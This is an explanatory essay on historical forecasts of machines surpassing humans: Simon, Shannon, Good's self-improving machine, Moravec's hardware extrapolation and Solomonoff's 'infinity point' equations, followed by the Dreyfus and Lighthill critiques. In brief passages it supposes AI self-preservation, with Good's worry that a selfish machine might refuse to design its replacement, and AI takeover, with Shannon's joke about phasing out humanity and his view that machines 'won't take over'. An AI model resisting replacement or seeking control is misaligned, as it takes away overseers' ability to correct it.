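# Machines surpassing humans in mathematics, science, management and chess, and what economic control by AI would mean

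## What was predicted, and what "surpassing humans" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. Since the field began in the 1950s, some of its leading researchers have predicted that machines would outdo people, first in chess and mathematics, then in science and management, and eventually in nearly everything. Some people also expect that if machines did all the work, they would end up controlling the economy.

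Much of the argument is about general-purpose machine reasoning, in which one system can solve problems in many unrelated fields, rather than programs built for one task. The best-known forecasts don't always make clear which kind they are about. Three of them covered several fields. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made one in 1957 with his colleague Allen Newell and another alone in 1960. The third is a list of goals that Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, drew up in 1984.

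### Ten years, then twenty

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text was joint work with Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as production schedules, and the speech began with the limits of the field. The field had succeeded with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, but executives mostly face problems without that structure. For example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy has to find the right words, and no algorithm exists for that.

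Simon and Newell thought computers had started to solve these problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. Their best example was a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. They also pointed to a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart and to a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few such examples.

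Simon and Newell then made four predictions for the next ten years, up to 1967, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Their broadest claim had no specific date. They predicted that in "a visible future" the range of problems computers could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

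The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarized him as calling the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and set out to answer each charge.

Two years later Simon made the much larger claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Read literally, that means by 1980. *This week in The History of AI* traces the line to his book *The New Science of Management Decision*. The date often given for Simon's forecast, 1985, comes from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay he wrote the same year for *Management and Corporations, 1985*, a symposium volume edited by Anshen and Bach (1960).

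People usually quote the "any work" line by itself. Muehlhauser (2016), who reread many of the early forecasts in context, prints the surrounding passage. Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any job, but that the jobs they actually did would depend on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer gains by doing what it is relatively best at, even if another producer is better at everything. He expected people to keep some manual work, the operation of earth-moving equipment, some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found the same division of labour in the essay about 1985 and thought that its predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research.

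Muehlhauser doubts, based on this passage, that Simon was forecasting human-level machines, meaning machines that do intellectual work about as well as a capable person. This reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage leaves people with work even when machines are better at every task, so Simon's list of jobs for people doesn't imply a limit on what he thought machines could do. His forecast about machine ability was as sweeping as it sounds, even though he predicted only modest effects on employment.

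### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

By the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had stopped making forecasts like these. Techniques that worked on small, simplified problems had failed on bigger ones. Funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, fell around 1973. After a critical report by James Lighthill, the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Muehlhauser quotes the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the field moved during the 1970s from general problem-solving systems to "expert programs", partly because general ones were "very hard" to build.

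An expert system, in the sense that became standard, applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists in one narrow field. In *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a lecture from the mid-1980s, Simon described how the medical ones worked. A program such as MYCIN or CADUCEUS stored many diseases, each linked to its symptoms. A doctor entered the patient's first symptoms, and the program retrieved the diseases that fitted them. It then requested the tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. As results came in, it gave one diagnosis more and more weight until it could reach a conclusion.

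Narrow programs did make money, though. R1, which configured customers' orders at the computer maker DEC, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut. Muehlhauser finds mixed evidence on whether people in these years expected general machine intelligence or just useful narrow products, but leans towards thinking they expected narrow products.

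A researcher in 1984 had good reasons to avoid general-purpose reasoning. The last generation's promises about it had failed in public, and customers were paying for something else. That year, a panel of senior AI scientists warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". Some people, including Allen Newell, kept working on it anyway. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) follows his work from the early General Problem Solver to Soar, a program built around a unified theory of how minds work. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec continued to argue that general machines were coming. But the collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of anything like human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and two of those are Moravec's.

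### Shannon's four goals for 2001

Shannon's list was therefore unusual for its time. Soni and Goodman (2017) report in *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of their biography *A Mind at Play*, that in 1984 he proposed four goals for AI to reach by 2001. A chess program would be crowned world champion, a poetry program would have a piece accepted by the *New Yorker*, and a mathematical program would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Finally, a stock-picking program would outperform the prime rate (the interest rate banks charge their best customers) by 50 per cent. Shannon called this last goal the "most important".

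The biographers' notes cite an untitled 1984 document among Shannon's papers. The biographers paraphrase his list and quote only a few phrases of it, so his exact wording is less certain than Simon and Newell's. Shannon was listing goals the field might hope to achieve by 2001, so it is a bit unfair to score them as outright predictions. He did not expect a computer to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in open-ended conversation, within his lifetime. He added, half joking, that success on all four goals could begin a "phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race".

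### Better than whom?

Between them, the two lists use at least four different standards for what it would take to surpass people.

Some items require only that a machine match an ordinary professional, since many working composers write music that critics respect and working poets get published in the *New Yorker*. Developers of expert systems aimed for about this level. Simon told Creative Computing (1983) that CADUCEUS was good enough for a physician with a difficult case to bring in as a consultant, which is high praise but doesn't make it the best diagnostician. Other forecasters used a lower standard than professional skill, such as the "adult human level" that a 1972 survey asked computer scientists about.

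Winning the chess title means beating the best individual player. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good extended this standard to all intellectual work, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Two forecasters, one thinking of Good's machine and the other of the 1972 survey, could agree about every technical fact and still give dates decades apart.

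When Shannon wrote, mathematicians had been failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 125 years, so a program that proved it would have outdone the whole research community, but only on that one problem. A research community also decides which questions are worth asking, checks its members' work and trains their successors, and a single proof would not show that a program could do those things.

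The remaining standard is money. Shannon's goal for a stock-picking program was a rate of return, with no human opponent to beat. If the prime rate is 10 per cent, the program has to earn 15. People could already do that, including Shannon. In *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), he read out the annual growth of twelve holdings, nine of which had beaten 15 per cent. Employers usually care whether a machine does the work more cheaply than people do, which doesn't depend on skill alone. R1 paid for itself without having to be cleverer than DEC's best engineer, while a machine that was better than anyone could still cost too much to run.

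The number of fields one system has to cover also matters. A separate program for each item would satisfy both lists. Only Simon and Newell's undated sentence about the range of the human mind and Simon's "any work" line extend to a machine that could do everything, and even "any work" could allow a different machine for each job.

A program that beats every chess player in the world but can do nothing else has surpassed humanity at chess by the standard of the best individual. Yet it cannot do the job of an ordinary chess professional, who probably also teaches children, writes a column and persuades sponsors to pay for tournaments. A machine can meet the standard that looks harder and fail the one that looks easier, because the first measures winning games and the second measures earning a living from chess.

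### Being able to do a job, getting it, and having power

The same program shows why ability alone doesn't determine who does the work. Simon and Newell allowed for this in 1957 with their proviso about the rules. If the organisers keep computers out, the strongest player in the world is not the world champion. In business the obstacle is more often cost. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, argued that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences of switching. Langlois went further, arguing that it would still make economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines brilliant at one well-defined thing, whatever AI research might make possible. His claim rests on economics, so a change in the price of general-purpose systems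 could overturn it.

Now suppose the organisers let the program enter and it wins the title. It still has no say over the rules, the prize money or who plays next year. Those are decision rights, meaning recognised powers to settle a question without anyone else's approval. For the larger predictions, economic control means holding the decision rights that determine what an economy produces, how, and for whom, in a way that others cannot easily reverse. A stock-picking program that beats the market has ability and a job, but it has very little control if its client can withdraw the money tomorrow.

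Shannon treated these questions separately, though his answers weren't consistent. In 1987 he told Liversidge that he was "rooting for machines", that within a century or so they might do almost everything better than people, and that a robot president of the United States "could be". In *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, the science writer John Horgan reports that when they spoke two years later, Shannon found it plausible that "in a few decades machines will be beyond humans" and was not worried, saying, "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over."

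He gave no further argument, and his remark applies only if people build the machines. Thirty years earlier, in 1959, Good had described a different case, in which somebody puts a good enough machine to work on designing a better one.

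## The case that machines will overtake people in every intellectual field

Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine became the best-known argument that machines will overtake people at everything. The argument includes no dates and assumes that the first such machine exists. Two later forecasters tried to fill those gaps. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would be as powerful as a brain. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name, wrote equations for how quickly research would speed up once machines could do it.

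### A machine that designs machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine "could design even better machines" than its builders could. The better machine could then do the same. This loop, in which machines speed up the research that produces better machines, is research feedback.

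A few years earlier Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described how machines might come to overtake people. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself.

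His guess for all this was 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs like retrieving information. One possible reason, he wrote in a note, is that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, just as some companies and countries are too big. He found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more convincing (a bigger head might make us top-heavy, for example), and thought it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling.

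Good assumed more than his argument needs. A machine that outdid people only at designing machines could start the loop, and one of its successors could learn medicine or law. But people tend to take more from the argument than it proves. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. An explosion requires gains that stay large and come quickly, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as an open problem.

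### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec became interested in the subject in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's computer was far too slow to run his vision programs in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, instead thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, or as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

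Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people, at least at things people do naturally, like seeing. He compared AI to aviation. An underpowered aircraft is very hard to get off the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the builders can refine it afterwards. He argued that faster computers would likewise let AI researchers get crude methods working and refine them later, instead of searching for efficient ones that might not exist.

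This reasoning underlies hardware extrapolation, which predicts when machines will reach human ability by projecting when computers will match the brain's estimated processing power. Moravec made the method famous in *Mind Children* (1988) and set out its steps most clearly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

He started with the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. In 1991 that was the power of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world.

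The next step is to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec did this by counting neurons and got ten trillion operations a second. He later switched to volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion. Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, also scaled up from the retina and got between one trillion and 100 trillion. His estimate only mildly supports Moravec's, because any estimate that starts from the retina has to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per neuron or per gram.

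The estimate also assumes very good programming. One hundred trillion instructions a second is 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, but nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available. In 1997 a personal computer could do a little over 100 million instructions a second, so it needed to become about a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. According to Moravec, capacity had doubled every two years for decades after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12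 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1998, twenty doublings at those rates would finish in 2038, 2028 and 2018 respectively, and Moravec predicted that computers would reach the required speed in the 2020s.

In the early 1970s Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take one trillion operations a second, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised the requirement to 100 trillion, but computing costs had begun falling faster, so the date for a $1,000 machine was still around 2030. Large errors in the estimate change the date relatively little. If computers double in power every 18 months, an estimate of the brain that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by only ten years.

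The argument is weakest in assuming that a computer with the brain's power could do what a brain does. Moravec's evidence for this came from the history of AI. General computer power grew about a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second throughout, because researchers had less and less money for each machine. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes how they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Then the power available to them began to rise, and within a few years programs were reading text, recognising speech and driving cars across the country.

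Moravec expected machines to keep overtaking people until they could do everything. He described human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising computing power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Because a computer is a universal machine, able to run any program, he saw no height at which the water had to stop. Many people are surprised that machines find hand-eye coordination harder than chess, but he thought this followed from evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and we do it badly.

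The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on the 1998 paper, questioned its history. He pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on processing speed. Those researchers had picked problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, which a faster computer would not increase. Moravec replied that most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He seems to concede much of Hanson's point, since somebody still has to get that knowledge into the machine.

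In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that roboticists would develop the necessary software in roughly the order that evolution did, starting with reptile-like robots in 2000–2010, followed by robots that learned like mammals in the next decade, then ones that could imagine their surroundings, and finally ones that could reason, in 2030–2040. After that, machines could in principle run companies and do research. This is a research plan, and falling computer prices don't show that it would work or how long each stage would take. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave 2040 for a robot with human intellectual abilities, about a decade after his date for affordable hardware.

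Moravec's $1,000 covers only the robot's processor, so it also leaves out training. He foresaw that big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. At the same price per operation, the factory's computer would cost $1 million, which a company could easily afford. If 1,000 times the robot's computing power is even roughly enough for training, leaving out that cost weakens the forecast much less than leaving out the cost of software.

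### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff was less worried about hardware than about theory. In 1960 he had invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical account of how to predict the next item in any sequence of data. In 1985, when most of the field's money was going into expert systems, Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, laid out a route to machines far beyond human ability. It had one past milestone and six future ones:

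- **A.** The Dartmouth meeting of 1956.
- **B.** A general theory of problem solving, covering even the kind we call creative or insightful. He thought anything from 1 to 50 years was possible, and 2 to 25 years much more likely.
- **C.** A machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D.** A machine that can read almost any English text and store most of it in a form it can use. Reaching both C and D might take as little as five or ten years after B.
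- **E.** A machine with general problem-solving ability near a human's in the areas its designers chose, presumably mathematics, science and industry. This would take "only a few years more".
- **F.** A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, not much more than ten years after E.
- **G.** A machine with many times that capacity, about 11 years later by his calculation.

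Solomonoff gave intervals rather than calendar years for the future milestones. The transcriber of the online copy added the list of years at the start of the paper, such as 2001–2055 for E and 2022–2076 for G. Those dates come from adding up delays that Solomonoff stated quite loosely. If "a few years" means three, the range he considered more likely for B puts E between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

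He considered B the bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems was drawing graduate students away from it. Machines had also made little progress on C. Newell and Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for improving itself.

Solomonoff allowed that Japan's Fifth Generation project might produce something superficially like E without a general theory, by putting a great many expert systems into one very fast computer. He had doubts because expert systems imitate conscious thought, and many of the more interesting human activities are mostly unconscious. Moravec raised the same objection against Newell, Simon and McCarthy. Solomonoff thought D required learning, because the meanings of words depend so much on context that no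 programmer could write all the rules.

Once one machine had reached E, getting to F would mostly take money. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but its owners could copy what it had learned into a second one for almost nothing. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for the progress of computing, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them.

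### The infinity point

To get from there to G, Solomonoff turned research feedback into a pair of equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy a machine community as large as the human one in a single year at the starting price. Then:

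dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the money spent times what a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage improvement in computers is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff believed the cost of computing was halving every four years with the human community alone, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. When there are as many machine researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the halving time drops to two years.

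The two equations combine into one. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying both sides by R gives R dx/dt = Ac(Rx), and since Rx is dc/dt, this becomes R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt. Integrating gives Rx = Ac²/2 plus a constant, and because c and x both start at 1, the constant must be R − A/2. Replacing Rx with dc/dt once more gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to c, and every doubling takes the same time. Here the rate depends on c², so once c is large, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 10 to 20 takes about seven months, and going from 20 to 40 takes about three and a half. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never adds up to more than 2, so for any positive R, c becomes infinite on a definite date.

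Integrating 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 to infinity gives the wait in years. Solomonoff published 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01. Redoing the integral gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, so his figures are slightly too high, but not by enough to matter. The wait is not very sensitive to money, since cutting the budget to a hundredth makes it less than five times as long.

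He estimates that a machine with the computing power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in 40 years. Ten thousand machines would then cost $100 million in 2025, the starting point for his equations. Spending $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a community annually (R = 0.1), and the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

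Most of the growth comes near the end. With R = 0.1, machine researchers equal human ones after about 5.3 years, and the whole community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. If computers kept improving at the old rate regardless of the machines' work, the same spending would leave the community only 4.3 times its original size after 11 years, so nearly all of the explosive growth comes from machines speeding up the improvement of computers.

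Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. When one turns up in science, he wrote, it usually means the equations have broken down near that point. Reaching G required only a hundredfold increase in 11 years, which he thought very likely. He singled out the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. So far they had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut costs by several more factors of ten. Beyond that, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

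Ray Solomonoff thought a scientific community 100 times larger would do a century's work in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving within twelve months. Machines might help administer very large projects and explain new technologies, which people would be foolish to use without an explanation. Machines could also predict the effects of social decisions, although publishing a prediction can change what happens. Solomonoff was not certain people would use any of this wisely, given how they had handled nuclear energy. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), calls his "Infinity Point" an early version of the "Singularity" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised.

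He also added two afterthoughts to the paper. The first was that his estimate of $10 million for a brain's worth of hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If costs halved every four years, that would delay the developments he predicted by 6 to 13 years. The second was that he had probably overestimated how big a machine it would take to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and probably much more. He wrote that two experts are worth more sharing one head than sharing one room, because human scientists have to communicate through speech and writing, which are slow and leave out a lot of what each of them is thinking. The parts of one large machine would all have rapid access to each other.

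### When each gain makes the next one harder

Neither afterthought touches the assumption that matters most. In the second equation, a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement in computers, however good the computers already are. It is at least as natural to suppose that the easy improvements come first. One way to include this is to weaken the equation as x rises:

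d(ln x)/dt = Ac·x^(−b)

If b is 0, this is Solomonoff's model. If b is 1, every doubling of computing power per dollar also doubles the research needed for the next percentage gain.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that, when x is large, c grows in proportion to x^((1+b)/2). The speed at which x increases, dx/dt, is then proportional to x^((3−b)/2). A quantity that grows in this way becomes infinite in a finite time only if that last power is greater than 1, which requires b to be less than 1. When b is exactly 1 the growth is exponential, and above 1 it is slower than exponential. With R kept at 0.1, the results are:

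| b | Research needed for the same percentage gain, each time x doubles | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | c infinite after 11 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | c infinite after about 26 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times as much | c infinite after about 147 years |
| 1 | twice as much | never infinite; x eventually doubles about every 5.3 years |
| 2 | four times as much | never infinite; x eventually grows as the square of time |

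The infinity still occurs with a fair amount of difficulty, but long before b reaches 1 it is too far away to be interesting. At b = 1, the machines don't even keep up the four-year doubling that human researchers managed alone at the start. Good's argument has the same gap, and whether there is an explosion depends on the value of a number like b.

The history of hardware gives a rough hint about b. On Moravec's curve, the computing power available at a given price was doubling every year in the late 1990s. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied the chips that now do most AI work. For each year's best NVIDIA chips from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit calculating speed grew by 68.7 per cent a year and the launch price by 22.7 per cent, so speed per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years. The comparison is loose because the two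 series measure different things, but progress per dollar seems to have slowed. The number of people improving chips can hardly have fallen since the 1990s, so a slowdown is what one would expect if b is above zero. It doesn't show whether b is above 1, and better software, as well as better chips, could raise x.

### What a brain's worth of hardware costs now

Moravec's price forecasts were good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion "bit-operations" a second. This unit is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a dollar bought about 88 billion 16-bit operations a second. At that price, the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain in 1988 cost about $114. The 100 trillion he estimated later cost about $1,140, and he had predicted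 a price of $1,000 before 2030.

Solomonoff never said how many operations a second a brain performs, so this test of his price forecast uses Moravec's estimate. Solomonoff expected a brain-equivalent to cost about $10,000 in 2025. Even at the higher figure of 100 trillion operations a second, the real price was about a ninth of that, and ten thousand brain-equivalents would have cost around $11 million instead of $100 million. His assumption that the price would halve every four years was too cautious. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years, and since 2023 Epoch AI has put the doubling time for AI chips at 1.7 years. Halving every 2.5 years for four decades would cut the price by a factor of about 65,000, compared with Solomonoff's 1,000.

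These comparisons make both men look somewhat more accurate than they were. They use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs often don't reach, and they leave out the server around the chip. The $1,140 figure also covers only a fraction of a chip, and chips are sold whole. An H100, a standard AI processor, cost about $26,000 in 2025. Memory is a bigger problem for Moravec. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 terabytes and expected computers to keep having roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they always had. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar grew by only 5.8 per cent a year for the best NVIDIA chips, while speed per dollar grew by about 37 per cent a year, by the growth rates above. A buyer in 2025 could get the brain's speed for Moravec's price, but not its memory on the same chip.

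Both forecasters were much more wrong about how much people would spend. Moravec assumed that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines because they would never get expensive ones, and Solomonoff based his calculation on the world spending $10 million a year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips add up to about $196 billion in 2025. At Solomonoff's price for a machine community, that gives an R of nearly 2,000. With that R, his equations produce an infinite research community in about six weeks. If only a tenth of the money had been spent on machine researchers, they would produce one in four and a half months.

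That didn't happen, and there are two possible explanations. The first is that the equations contain no delays. In them, a larger research community improves computers immediately, but in reality it takes years to design a chip and build the factory for it. The second, which Solomonoff would probably have given, is that his timeline starts only when somebody has a machine at Milestone E, able to do a computer scientist's work. Buying the hardware for such a machine does not by itself produce one.

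## The case that machines will not, or not by this route

Some of AI's best-known critics doubted that anyone could write the programs, at least with the methods of the time. Others accepted that machines might perform as well as the forecasters expected, but thought this would settle fewer questions than people supposed. Hardware was never the main worry for either group.

### Experts who don't follow rules

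Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, both taught at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they attacked the assumption behind expert systems, which is that specialists reason from rules that a programmer can write down. The brothers thought people start with rules and gradually leave them behind. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarised the stages with examples from driving and chess:

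| Stage | How the person decides | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reads 10 | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses maxims about things learned from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
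| Competent | Chooses a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it | On an exit ramp, weighs up speed, road surface and hurry, then decides whether to brake | Decides to go for the king and lets other pieces go |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then chooses between braking and easing off | Sees that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
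| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Eases off and brakes without thinking about it | Sees the best move |

Experts usually recognise a situation and know how to respond without working it out, much as a politician recognises thousands of faces. If that's right, experts who try to state their rules can't state what makes them experts, and a program built from their answers will be competent at best. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Hubert Dreyfus (1998) allowed for exceptions such as the medical program MYCIN, which he thought succeeded only because its narrow field needed no common sense.

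The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and he still won the series. But this was one player, and Dreyfus reports no comparison games without the adding. The experiment suggests that a master can play well by recognition alone, but it doesn't show that he plays his best that way. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) respond to a critic who called the claim that experts never search or analyse "inconsistent with empirical data". The argument against expert systems could hold even if the critic is right, since it requires only that experts can't put some essential part of their skill into rules.

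Programs that learn from data avoid the problem, because their builders don't need anyone's rules. The builders supply examples, or a way of scoring results, and a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the program does well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than a description of the game. The computer still follows instructions, but these are for arithmetic and contain no advice about chess. The skill AlphaZero acquires looks a lot like expertise as the Dreyfuses describe it.

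The Dreyfus brothers were largely right about expert systems, but for reasons that don't apply to the programs that replaced them. Even their narrower claim, about rule-based programs, has a counterexample in chess, where mostly hand-written programs reached the top by searching enormous numbers of positions. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* repeated the claim in 1992, arguing that nobody could capture common sense in rules and features. A rule-based program with ordinary common sense would refute that, but nobody has built one.

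Dreyfus's remaining argument is that people get beyond competence only if they take their successes and mistakes to heart. He cited Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving and eventually burned out. That may well be true of nurses, but AlphaZero improved without feelings, by learning from the result of each game. The argument is stronger for work where nobody can tell quickly whether a decision was good, because there a program has no result to learn from.

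### Too many possibilities

James Lighthill spent two months reading about AI before writing a survey that did British research much harm. In the survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he blamed much of the field's disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". Programs that did well on a table top with a few coloured blocks failed in larger worlds because the number of possibilities grew too fast.

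He gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a program plans by trying every sequence of actions and can check a million sequences a second. If the table top allows five actions at each step, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 plans of six steps, and checking them takes about a sixtieth of a second. In a kitchen that allows 50 actions at each step, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, six-step plans, and checking them takes over four hours. Checking every twelve-step plan in the same kitchen would take 7.7 million years. Even a computer a million times faster, the improvement Moravec was waiting for in 1997, could plan only three or four steps further ahead in the same time.

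McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually reduced it with heuristics, or rules of thumb. If such a rule cuts the 50 actions at each step to the three most promising, a twelve-step plan has 531,441 versions, which the program checks in half a second.

Lighthill complained that the rules of thumb in these programs came from people. In chess programs, he wrote, "The intelligence contribution is human", and a general-purpose program would need somebody to supply that kind of knowledge about everything. McCarthy agreed that getting knowledge of the world into programs was very difficult and didn't claim that anyone had solved the problem.

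Much of the answer has since come from programs that learn their own shortcuts, but these shortcuts can fail. If a shortcut includes a good action among its three candidates 95 per cent of the time, and a single miss ruins the plan, a twelve-step plan has only about a 54 per cent chance of avoiding one. Long tasks therefore remain harder than short ones even when the search is fast.

The combinatorial explosion is a fact of arithmetic, but some of the conclusions Lighthill drew from it have turned out to be wrong. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the prospects for commercially useful translation were poor. Machines now do both, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that language models have made a translation program relatively trivial to develop. But he also reported a general view that nobody would build highly general learning systems in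 the twentieth century, which proved correct, and he refused to guess about the twenty-first.

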